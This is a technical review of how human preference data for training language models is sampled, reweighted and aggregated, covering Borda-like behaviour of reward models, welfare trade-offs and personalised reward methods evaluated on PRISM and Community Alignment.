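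Ali and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 75% to 95%. Random mistakes would make the measured differences too small. If the judge gave the wrong verdict on emotional awareness 15% of the time, regardless of which model wrote the response, a true difference of 0.07 would be measured as 0.049. Systematic mistakes are more worrying because they could create a difference that users wouldn't notice, for example if the judge tended to favor a style that a model had learned from one group's ratings. Agreement with two experts wouldn't rule this out.

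### Reweighting an unbalanced sample

A developer whose raters don't match the population can recruit more people or give some of the existing ratings more weight. The standard method of reweighting, post-stratification, divides raters into groups and gives each member of a group the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

Suppose 100 raters choose between responses X and Y. Eighty belong to group A, and 70% of them prefer X. Twenty belong to group B, and 30% of them prefer X. X therefore gets 56 votes from A and 6 from B, or 62% support.

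If the two groups are the same size in the population, each rater from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each rater from B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 56 votes from A now count as 35 and the 6 from B as 15, so support for X falls from 62% to 50%. The apparent preference for X was entirely due to A being overrepresented among the raters.

This correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people now determine half of the result. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

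$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{156.25} = 64$$

The weighted result is about as precise as one from 64 people who needed no weighting, so its margin of error is 25% wider than it would be with 100 such people.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of correction also improves trained models. The researchers took 3,000 real tweets that many people had labelled as offensive or not, and simulated two equally common types of rater, one more easily offended than the other. They then trained a text classifier on balanced and unbalanced sets of labels.

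In the most unbalanced set, each tweet had nine labels from the less easily offended type and three from the more easily offended type. When each type's chance of calling a tweet offensive differed from the original by 30 percentage points, a tweet that half the population would find offensive was labeled offensive only about 35% of the time. Classifiers trained on unbalanced sets gave less accurate estimates of the share of people who would object, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. But a standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, because an estimate that drops from 80% to 65% still counts as a "yes". A developer who checked only the yes-or-no predictions could have missed the problem.

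Eckman and colleagues took a dataset in which each tweet had six labels from one type of rater and three from the other, and corrected the imbalance by copying the three. A classifier trained on the corrected set gave almost the same estimates as one trained on balanced labels. Counting the copies, the corrected set has 12 labels per tweet, but its effective sample size is only eight. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying brought no clear improvement across the whole test set, though it seemed to help on tweets that divided the original raters. The raters in the experiment were simulated, so the researchers knew each one's type and had chosen how the types differed. They also trained classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot tuned with DPO.

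### Why small intersecting groups defeat reweighting

Reweighting works in the example with groups A and B because B has 20 members. But people belong to many groups at once. If a developer also divides the raters into two genders, three age bands and two levels of education, there are 24 combinations, and B's 20 members are spread over 12 of them. Some of those 12 will probably have nobody, and the formula for their weight then divides by zero.

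A combination with only one member is hardly better. Suppose one person in a sample of 100 is the only member of a group that makes up 10% of the population. That person gets a weight of 10 and everyone else gets about 0.91, which reduces the effective sample size to 55. If that person changes their mind, the result moves by ten percentage points. Dividing PRISM's 31 Muslim participants by gender and three age bands would leave about five people in each combination, from several countries.

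Larger datasets also have too few comparisons when raters are divided by several characteristics at once. HUMAINE recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons for each group. Combining the three characteristics gives 36 combinations in the United States and 60 in the United Kingdom. If the roughly 24,000 comparisons were spread evenly, each combination would have about 250. But the 28 models form 378 pairs, so most combinations would have no data on many pairs.

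Even a single demographic group can have too few votes for a reliable comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, with 33 models, but restricts its analysis to 15 of them to have enough connected comparisons within each group. The smallest ethnic group had 1,392 votes, an average of at most about 13 for each of the 105 pairs of those 15 models.

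Petrova and colleagues handle sparse data with a hierarchical model, which uses the whole dataset to estimate each group's preferences. It gives every AI model an overall score, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. To estimate what young Black Democrats think of an AI model, it adds the adjustments for young people, Black people and Democrats to the overall score. This method can produce an estimate even for a combination with very few raters, but it assumes that the effects add up. If young Black Democrats dislike an answer for a reason that young people, Black people and Democrats in general don't share, the estimate will miss it, and only more raters from that combination could reveal the difference.

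### Choosing the population

Weights can correct only for characteristics that the dataset records. They also work only if the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group, which may be untrue of people who regularly do paid online studies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of raters' psychological state, which poor working conditions might affect. The influence of that state on ratings is still a hypothesis, but the paper identifies a weakness in testing that applies to any bias the whole pool shares. If developers train and test a reward model on ratings from the same pool, the bias will appear in both sets, and the model can pass the test by reproducing it.

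Someone also has to decide which population the weights should match. In the example with groups A and B, support for X was 50% because the target population was half A and half B. If a product's users were 90% A, the same ratings would put support for X at 66%. The calculation can't show whether a developer should match the weights to current users, a country's adults, or the people an answer affects.

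The right choice of raters depends partly on why the developer is asking people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says raters can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence, or exercise authority. A company that wants responses to follow its style guide can use a few well-trained raters, whatever their backgrounds. If it wants to know whether a joke offends Muslims, it needs evidence from many Muslims, and a representative national sample would contain too few. If it wants the public to decide whether a model should take sides on abortion, the panel needs a legitimate claim to speak for the public. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each, so one model might need several panels.

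## How does the way ratings are combined change the result?

The same ratings from the same raters can produce different winners under different aggregation rules, the procedures that turn many judgements into one decision. Suppose group A makes up 60% of the raters and group B the other 40%. Raters in the same group agree on the rating of each of three responses, X, Y and Z.

| Response | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Mean rating | Lower group rating |
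|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 10 | 46 | 10 |
| Y | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Z | 45 | 95 | 65 | 45 |

In a majority vote, each rater votes for their favourite response, and X wins with 60% of the votes. A Borda count uses each rater's whole ranking. With three responses, a rater gives two points to the best, one to the next and none to the worst. X averages 1.2 points, Y 1.0 and Z 0.8, so X wins again.

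Z has the highest mean rating because group B rates it so highly. A rule that protects the worse-off group, often called maximin, selects the response whose lower group rating is highest, which is Y. Each response wins under at least one reasonable rule, even though the ratings are the same.

### Does one person's 70 equal another's?

Majority vote and the Borda count use only each rater's ranking of the responses, so they work even if people use the rating scale in different ways. But they count a slight preference the same as a strong one.

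Averaging ratings makes sense only if a ten-point gap means the same thing for every rater. Group B's ratings span 85 points and group A's only 25. People in B may care more about the question, or they may just prefer to use the ends of the slider. A researcher who suspects the second explanation can rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 100. X then averages 60, Y 45 and Z 40, so X wins.

Maximin instead requires the same score to mean the same level of satisfaction in each group. Suppose people in A are stingy raters, and all their ratings should be 20 points higher. Correcting this raises every mean by 12 points, so Z still has the highest. But A's rating of Z rises to 65, so Z's lower rating is now above Y's 55, and the maximin choice changes from Y to Z.

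In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) defend adding up people's utilities with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. A utility is a number representing how much someone values an outcome. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences over uncertain outcomes obey the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

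However, the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Stretching group A's ratings has the same effect on the winner as giving its members more weight, so people who disagree about whether X or Z has the higher mean are disagreeing about weights. They can't settle this from the ratings alone, because an extreme slider position could reflect strong feelings or a habit of using extreme scores.

### Ordinary training works like a Borda count

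Standard feedback training has a built-in rule for combining ratings, so developers never have to choose one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. With three equally common candidates, ranking by this score gives the same order as counting points.

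The proof has two steps. When the fit is as good as possible, raising or lowering the score of one response can't improve it. This happens only if the response's average win rate according to the model equals its average win rate among the raters:

$$\text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}} \;=\; \text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } P(y \text{ chosen over } z)$$

The left-hand side rises with $r_y$, the score of response $y$, so a response that wins more often on average must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo already knew the equation, and *Distributional Preference Learning* restated the result for RLHF.

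The theorem holds under idealised conditions. There must be enough data to know the true share of raters who prefer each response to each alternative, the reward model must be able to score each response independently, and both responses in a comparison must come from the same pool of candidates. Real datasets have few comparisons per prompt, and real reward models score new responses using what they learned from others, so training in practice only approximates a Borda count.

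In the example, every pairwise contest splits 60–40, and the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and the developer tunes it with a penalty of weight 0.1, the tuned model answers X about 93% of the time. Group A's average rating rises from 57 to 69, while group B's falls from 53 to 13. The average over everyone falls from 55 to 47, so training has made the model worse by mean rating.

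Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and report the classic criticism that it can reward blandness. In the example, however, Y loses to X even though Y is nobody's last choice and 40% of raters strongly dislike X. A compromise can win a Borda count only if there are enough weaker responses for it to beat.

### Copies and majority labels

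Because a Borda score depends on the other candidates, adding a near-copy of one response can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds W, a clumsier paraphrase of Y, and everyone ranks it just below Y. X beats each of its three rivals among 60% of raters. Y beats X among 40%, Z among 60% and W among 100%, an average of 67%. Y now wins the Borda count, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. The effect is smaller if fewer raters think W is worse than Y, and Y overtakes X only if more than 80% do.

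Near-copies of a response are common because language models tend to word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues argue that a reward model should give nearly identical responses nearly identical scores, and that adding a copy shouldn't change the scores of unrelated responses by much. A Bradley-Terry model can fail this test, so the scores may depend on how many versions of an answer the developer happened to generate. Writing candidate responses together so that they differ, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, should reduce the number of copies.

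Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the reward model can also change how responses are ranked. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. With W included, X wins all three of its contests and so ranks above Y. Majority labels also make a 51–49 result count as much as a 99–1 result.

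### A reward model can overrule everyone

Some failures come from the form of the reward model. If everyone prefers one response to another, an aggregation rule shouldn't rank them the other way round. A Borda count based on every pair meets this basic requirement, but a reward model that scores responses from a few shared features may not.

Suppose a reward model scores responses by adding up points for religious content and clarity. Of the raters, 60% like religious content and 40% dislike it. Everyone prefers a clearer answer when the religious content is the same, but they all care more about religion. They compare two pairs of responses equally often:

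- In one pair, the responses are equally clear, and one has two more units of religious content.
- In the other, one response has one more unit of religious content but is one unit less clear.

In both pairs, 60% choose the more religious response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% share corresponds to a lead of 0.405 points. If $a$ is the weight on religious content and $b$ the weight on clarity, then

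$$2a = 0.405 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b = 0.405,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.20$ and $b \approx -0.20$. The reward model has learned to penalise clarity, which every rater likes. Half as much extra religious content produced the same share of votes, and the model can explain this only by treating the loss of clarity as an advantage.

The developer could correct this by also showing raters pairs that differ only in clarity, but the weight on clarity would still be negative if these made up less than about 4% of the comparisons. Modern reward models are far more flexible than this one, so they are less likely to make such a simple mistake. But they also have to apply what they learn from some responses to others, and in doing so they can carry over a pattern that fits the pooled votes without describing any rater.

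Ge and colleagues (2024) developed linear social choice, a framework for aggregating preferences that depend on shared features in this way. Wojtowicz and colleagues build on it in their study of real raters.

### What pairwise choices leave out

In the original example, X wins every contest 60–40. The votes would be the same if group B rated X at 50, Y at 52 and Z at 54, but X would then have the highest mean, 62, instead of the lowest. No rule that uses only the vote counts from these contests can pick the response with the highest mean in both cases.

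If raters sometimes choose inconsistently, their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by a number $\beta$. Raters choose more consistently when $\beta$ is larger. When $\beta$ is 10, a rater who values one response 0.05 more than another picks it 62% of the time, and a rater with a difference of 1 picks it almost every time.

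Now suppose 81% of raters prefer X to Z by 0.05, while 19% prefer Z to X by 1. X gets 50.4% of the votes. But averaged over the whole population, the majority's gain from choosing X is only 0.04 per person, while the minority's gain from choosing Z would be 0.19, nearly five times as much.

There is a limit to this loss when only two responses are available. A difference in utility of $d$ raises the chance of choosing the preferred response above 50% by at most $\beta d/4$, because the logistic curve is steepest at zero. It raises it by at least $d$ times the increase that a difference of 1 would produce, because the curve flattens out. If X wins the vote, the benefit from choosing Z can therefore exceed the benefit from choosing X by a factor of at most

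$$\frac{\beta/4}{\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}-\frac{1}{2}}$$

The factor is about 5 when $\beta$ is 10, and close to $\beta/2$ for larger values. Weak preferences gain the most votes relative to their strength, because someone who already chooses Z nearly every time can add few votes for it by preferring it more strongly. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the factor is close to 1, so pooled votes from very inconsistent raters track average utility well, provided there are enough of them. If raters are perfectly consistent, the factor has no upper limit.

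The argument assumes that all raters have the same $\beta$, that everyone's utilities are comparable, and that the developer tunes the model to give only the winner. Gölz and colleagues (2025), whose work Wojtowicz and colleagues cite, call this kind of loss distortion and study it for whole training methods. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises a model against pairwise preferences without scoring each response, achieves the best possible guarantees on welfare.

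Pairwise votes can also hide how people are divided. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) compare two populations that rank three options, a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank a first and c last, and the other half do the opposite. Every pairwise contest ends 50–50 in both populations, so a pooled reward model would give all three options the same score, although opinions are scattered in the first population and split into two opposing camps in the second.

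Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two standard measures of how divisive an option is require data on choices among three options at once. In the example, each option is the favourite of a third of the scattered population, while b is nobody's favourite in the polarised one. The rankings in CoVal contain this information. Community Alignment's choices among four responses contain some of it, but a developer who breaks each choice into pairs and pools them loses it. Pairwise data are enough if preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings. But pairwise data can't show whether they do, because the two populations in the example produce the same pairwise data.

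### What pooling costs real raters

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the effects of different rules for combining ratings on 2,387 Community Alignment raters who had each given at least 20 responses. They used a language model to convert each candidate response into numbers, which they reduced to 15 interpretable features. They then fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices. This gave each rater a linear utility function, which multiplies each feature of a response by that rater's weight for it and adds the results.

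They then calculated how well a model would serve each rater. For a pair of responses, a rater's welfare is

$$(\text{utility of A} - \text{utility of B}) \times \left(P(\text{model gives A}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs. A model that tosses a coin scores zero. If a rater values A two units more than B, a model that gives A 80% of the time scores 0.6 for that rater, and one that gives A 20% of the time scores −0.6.

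The utilitarian model in this study averages the raters' weights and always picks the response that scores higher on that average. For standard pooled training, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the fitted model gives each rater the same expected welfare as answering each prompt with the choice of a randomly drawn rater. This follows from the same matching of averages that produces the Borda result. The proof assumes that utilities are linear and that the training pairs have the same distribution as the pairs the model will be used on.

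The lottery also describes a model that gives each response with its fitted probability. Harder tuning makes the model give the top-scoring response more often. In the X, Y and Z example, drawing a rater and giving that person's favourite would produce X 60% of the time and Z 40% of the time. Group B's average rating would then be 44, compared with 13 after hard tuning towards X.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare is lost by following a randomly chosen rater, and repeated the calculation with data from three other studies. The majority column below gives the average share of people who would choose the more popular option in a comparison, according to the fitted preferences.

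| What people chose between | Average majority | Welfare lost by following a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney transplant | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language models' responses (Community Alignment) | 80% | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Outcomes of a trolley problem | 71% | 41.8% |

The 26% loss is a share of the utilitarian model's advantage over a coin toss. If the coin toss scored 50 points and the utilitarian model 60, following a random rater would score 57.4. The figure doesn't measure ordinary RLHF, because pooled training has the same effect as following a random rater only when raters choose with perfect consistency and each is equally likely to label any given pair.

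The utilitarian model, pooled training and the random-rater method each left some Community Alignment raters worse off than a coin toss would have. Raters whose preferences resemble the model's gain, and those with opposing preferences lose. Both effects are stronger when the model is more decisive. When choices were highly consistent, the random-rater method produced the least variation in welfare between raters.

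A developer can instead set a floor on welfare and, among the models that leave nobody below it, choose the one with the highest average. In effect, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the X, Y and Z example, suppose each group must average at least 50. The best solution is to answer Z 80% of the time and X 20%, which gives group A an average of 50, group B 78 and the whole population 61.2. The population average is 3.8 points lower than it would be if the model always answered Z.

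Allowing mixtures also changes the best choice under maximin. Giving X 45% of the time and Z 55% gives both groups an average of about 56, slightly better than the 55 they get from Y. But a user in group B who asks only once gets a response worth either 10 or 95 to them, and someone who received X might not consider the mixture fair even though it is fair on average.

In the Community Alignment dataset, floors raised the welfare of the worst-off raters but lowered the average. A few raters accounted for most of this drop because their preferences were so unlike everyone else's. Identifying those raters from these data would be risky, because estimates of how much each person's participation affected each other person were inconsistent. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each rater's choices in half and made these estimates from each half, the two sets correlated at only 0.39.

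The whole analysis also depends on comparing fitted utilities between people. Someone who chooses consistently gets larger weights, and so counts for more in the utilitarian average, than a distracted rater who is just as affected by the result. The fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for guessing, so they capture some but not all of what people wanted. Allowing for more complicated preferences would have changed the utilitarian result modestly. When the researchers assumed the more complicated model was true, using the simpler one reduced welfare by about 4%.

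### Raters who exaggerate

An advantage of following a randomly chosen rater, rather than averaging, is that nobody can gain by lying. A rater's answer matters only if that rater is chosen, and then an honest answer gets them what they want. Economists call such a rule strategyproof.

Raters can easily manipulate mean ratings. If everyone in group A rates X at 100 and the other two responses at 0, X's mean rises to 64 and Z's falls to 38, so group A gets its favourite. Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If group B pretends to like Y best, Y wins with 1.4 points to X's 1.2, and group B avoids the response it hates.

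Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if raters choose with perfect consistency, they can't gain by misreporting their preferences in pooled training, but otherwise they can. This matters little for existing datasets because their raters had no obvious stake in any model later trained on the data. It would matter more if a developer announced that a public vote would decide how its model handles abortion.

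### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues had about three toxicity ratings for each response, and they also tested several ways of combining them. They tuned the same seven starting models on each resulting version of the data and again used GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
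| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

The figure of 260 is an estimate based on the finding that raters disagreed on 85% of responses. Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and conclude that disagreement is useful information. But keeping every rating also provides about three times as much data as majority vote and about 20 times as much as requiring unanimity, and they don't report a test with training sets of equal size.

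Their own results suggest that the amount of data explains much of the difference. Using one rater's rating and keeping every rating both train the model on individual judgements. The main difference is that keeping every rating provides about three times as much data, and it reduced toxicity 66% more. Majority vote did barely better than using one rater. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three will often give different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" was often one person's opinion.

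Averaging is the most informative comparison because it produces one label per response, like majority vote, yet worked much better. It uses all three ratings, while majority vote may discard two. But averaging also removes the disagreement between raters, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The results are therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but weak evidence that a model learns from the disagreement itself.

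Lower toxicity is also an incomplete test of an aggregation rule, because a model that avoids every response some raters find toxic will score well even if other raters would have preferred a blunter answer.

The same researchers compared rating scales and found that the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225, and a two-point version by 0.198. They created the shorter scales by merging categories from the five-point scale, and for the two-point version they also dropped every neutral rating. The experiment therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. People given only two options from the start might have answered differently. The gap between five points and two is statistically significant (p = 0.014). The researchers report almost the same p-value for the gap between five points and three but call that result marginal, so one of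 the two values may be a misprint.

Developers also have to combine ratings of different qualities, which can conflict. The participants found 21% of emotionally aware responses toxic. When Ali and colleagues pooled the ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness to train one model, toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 in a matching run on toxicity alone. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount with either approach, so adding the second set of ratings weakened the effect on toxicity without a measurable gain.

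### When one person accepts several responses

All these rules are ways to choose a winner, but a rater may accept more than one response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who accepts both still has to reject one in a forced choice, and the reward model learns that the rejected answer is worse.

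To find out how common this is, the researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Three people saw each prompt with three responses from different language models, marked each response as acceptable or not, and explained why. They could accept all three or none. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

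The 79% follows largely from how often people said yes, so it isn't strong evidence of shared but varied standards. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses that a majority accepted. To address the worry that participants accepted responses indiscriminately, Chua and colleagues show that those who accepted more responses agreed with the majority about as often as the others did. But with such a high acceptance rate, people would usually agree with a majority by chance.

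The written explanations are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against the user's career, because they valued its realistic options. Choosing a single winner would have removed a response that people had good reasons to accept. But these are selected examples, and the sample is too small to show how often this happens in Malaysia or elsewhere.

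Choosing one winner can also exaggerate small differences. The response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but a majority accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. No response was the unique winner on 44 prompts, so some of A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

Developers can also ask raters which responses they accept and pick the one that the most raters accept, a rule called approval voting. If everyone in the X, Y and Z example accepts responses they rate at 50 or above, all of them accept Y, 60% accept X and 40% accept Z, so Y wins, as it does under maximin. But if people accept only responses they rate at 60 or above, nobody accepts Y and X wins. Raters who agree completely about the quality of a response may still draw this line in different places, so asking what people accept doesn't avoid the problem of comparing one person's scale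 with another's.

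## How are the datasets used to train and test pluralistic models?

An aggregation rule picks one response for everybody, but researchers also use these datasets to train models that adapt to groups or individuals, or that reproduce a population's distribution of answers. So far, personalised methods have predicted real raters' choices little better than a single shared model. On PRISM, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices correctly predicts about 64% of new choices, and most personalised methods do no better.

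### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can divide raters into groups, fit one reward model to each group's choices, and tune a single language model against all of them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the model $\pi$ that does best by the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \big(\text{average score that group } g\text{'s reward model gives to } \pi\text{'s answers}\big)$$

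The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also applies. Group robust preference optimisation (Ramesh et al., 2024) trains directly on the choices, as DPO does, without reward models. During training, it keeps shifting weight to the group whose choices the model predicts worst.

Group robust preference optimisation needs a group label for each rater, whereas MaxMin-RLHF can infer the groups from the raters' choices. Both methods need plenty of comparisons from every group. Group robust preference optimisation also has trouble with groups whose members disagree with each other. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, the standard measure of prediction error can't fall below 0.69, while for a group that splits 90–10 it can fall to 0.33. Training would keep adding weight to the divided group even after the model had learned everything its members share.

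Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared ways of combining group rewards on survey data from the Pew Research Center, treating each country as a group. A small language model, Gemma 2B, had to predict how people in a typical group would answer each question, and a separate predictor for each country scored its attempts. Srewa and colleagues combined the scores with a formula that covers both the average and the minimum:

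$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward from group $g$ and $N$ is the number of groups. If two groups give rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is close to the average, 0.65, when $\alpha$ is near zero. It falls to 0.52 when $\alpha$ is −5 and to 0.43 when $\alpha$ is −20. Their own version adjusts the weights during training to favour countries the model has served badly.

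With two of the reward measures, this version reached about 0.99 on a fairness index that runs from 0 to 1. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored between 0.83 and 0.98. But the index is lenient. It equals $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. Two countries with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.92, and two countries with 0.5 each would score a perfect 1. When the index is above 0.9, the adaptive method goes back to a plain average, so in the first example it would give no extra weight to the country with 0.5. The targets were also the predictors' estimates of each country's answers, so any errors in them would affect both the training and the test.

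### Shared features with personal weights

People in the same group often disagree, so other methods ignore groups and learn about each rater. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of features of responses from everyone's choices and give each person a weight for each feature. Person $u$'s score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the weighted sum

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, f_k(x,y)$$

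Suppose there are two features, roughly detail and warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0 and 3. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's total is 1.6 and B's is 0.6, while for someone with those weights swapped, A's total is 0.4 and B's is 2.4. Training fits the features and weights together, using the Bradley-Terry formula. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than fitting a whole reward model.

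Similarly, PAL (Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users, each with an ideal response, and scores responses by how close they come to that person's ideal. Both methods need rater identifiers and several choices from each rater, but no demographics. Some related methods have stricter data requirements. For example, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needs different people to rate the same prompts, so it couldn't use the original PRISM data directly.

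Bose and colleagues evaluated LoRe using data from 1,286 PRISM participants. They trained the features on data from half of the participants. For each person in the other half, they fitted personal weights to some of that person's conversations and tested on the rest. They reported 71% accuracy on these new users, compared with 61% for a pooled reward model and 59% for PAL.

Those figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that LoRe's published code formatted each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the reward model LoRe started from. They add that private correspondence with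 LoRe's developers indicated that the fault had affected the published results. Bose and colleagues tested all the methods on the same kind of processed responses, so the fault may also have distorted the figures for PAL and the pooled model.

Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Setting the personal part to zero turns it into a pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures what personalisation adds. They fitted it to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and it predicted about 67% of held-out choices. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Results were no better for the raters with the most data, and personal weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For 60 new raters, fitting personal weights to five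 pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Using more pairs removed this loss but produced no gain.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In a test with 60 invented users whose tastes conflicted, shared weights predicted 52% of choices and each user's own weights predicted 91%. When Eldagla and colleagues added a strong artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form.

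Uniform responses can't be the whole explanation, because most of the responses in Community Alignment were written to express different values. The features may be part of the problem, because Eldagla and colleagues built them from the internal representations of an existing reward model. Those representations may reflect what makes a response generally good without preserving what people disagree about.

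PRISM-X applied a similar idea to new conversations with real people. Kirk and colleagues represented each participant with a learned code, a weighted combination of shared components, and gave it to the language model before the prompt. When participants saw one response from each of the four models, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time and the model tuned on pooled preferences 28.5%. After full conversations, their average ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points out of 100.

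Personal reward models could also act as a jury. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), each juror's reward model ranks the candidate responses, and instant-runoff voting picks the winner by repeatedly eliminating the response with the fewest first places. Near-copies of a response don't affect the outcome under this rule. Developers can later add jurors by fitting new weights to the same features. Freedman tested the method with simulated jurors whose values came from different centuries. If the personal part of real raters' weights is as uninformative as Eldagla and colleagues found, nearly all the jurors would vote the same way, and the jury would add little.

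### Inferring preferences from a few ratings or a profile

Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues (2024), infers a hidden user type without fitting new weights. A neural network called an encoder converts a person's earlier choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model uses when scoring responses. A penalty during training keeps these lists close to a common bell curve, so a new user's list is more likely to resemble those used to train the reward model.

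A simpler option is to describe the user in a prompt and ask a language model which response that person would prefer. The description can list demographic facts or summarise the user's earlier ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier ratings. A language model proposes a possible reason for each of a user's choices, and the method keeps the reasons that help predict the same user's other choices. The model then writes a short description of the user, and the method can add a few informative examples of past choices.

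Ryan and colleagues compared these approaches on 723 PRISM participants, using 280 for training, 65 for adjusting settings and 378 for testing. The personalised methods could use some of each test user's choices to predict the rest. The table shows accuracy with three sizes of Llama model.

| Method | Information about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | none | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
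| Prompted judge | demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Prompted judge, best SynthesizeMe version | past choices | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| PAL | past choices | 56.8% | 54.2% | not tested |
| VPL | past choices | 58.3% | 58.2% | not tested |
| Pooled reward model | none | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

The pooled model scored highest at every size, but it had much more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on all the PRISM data outside the test set, 43,532 entries, while the 280 training users in the filtered benchmark supplied about 6,500 pairs. A fairer comparison is between the pooled model with and without SynthesizeMe's descriptions. Adding them lowered accuracy slightly for the two smaller models and raised it by half a point for the largest, but all the changes were within the margin of error.

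The prompted judges were also at a disadvantage because Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. They wanted cases where personal taste might matter, but other language models are likely to score close to 50% on such pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses the same PRISM test set, so the same caution applies to its scores.

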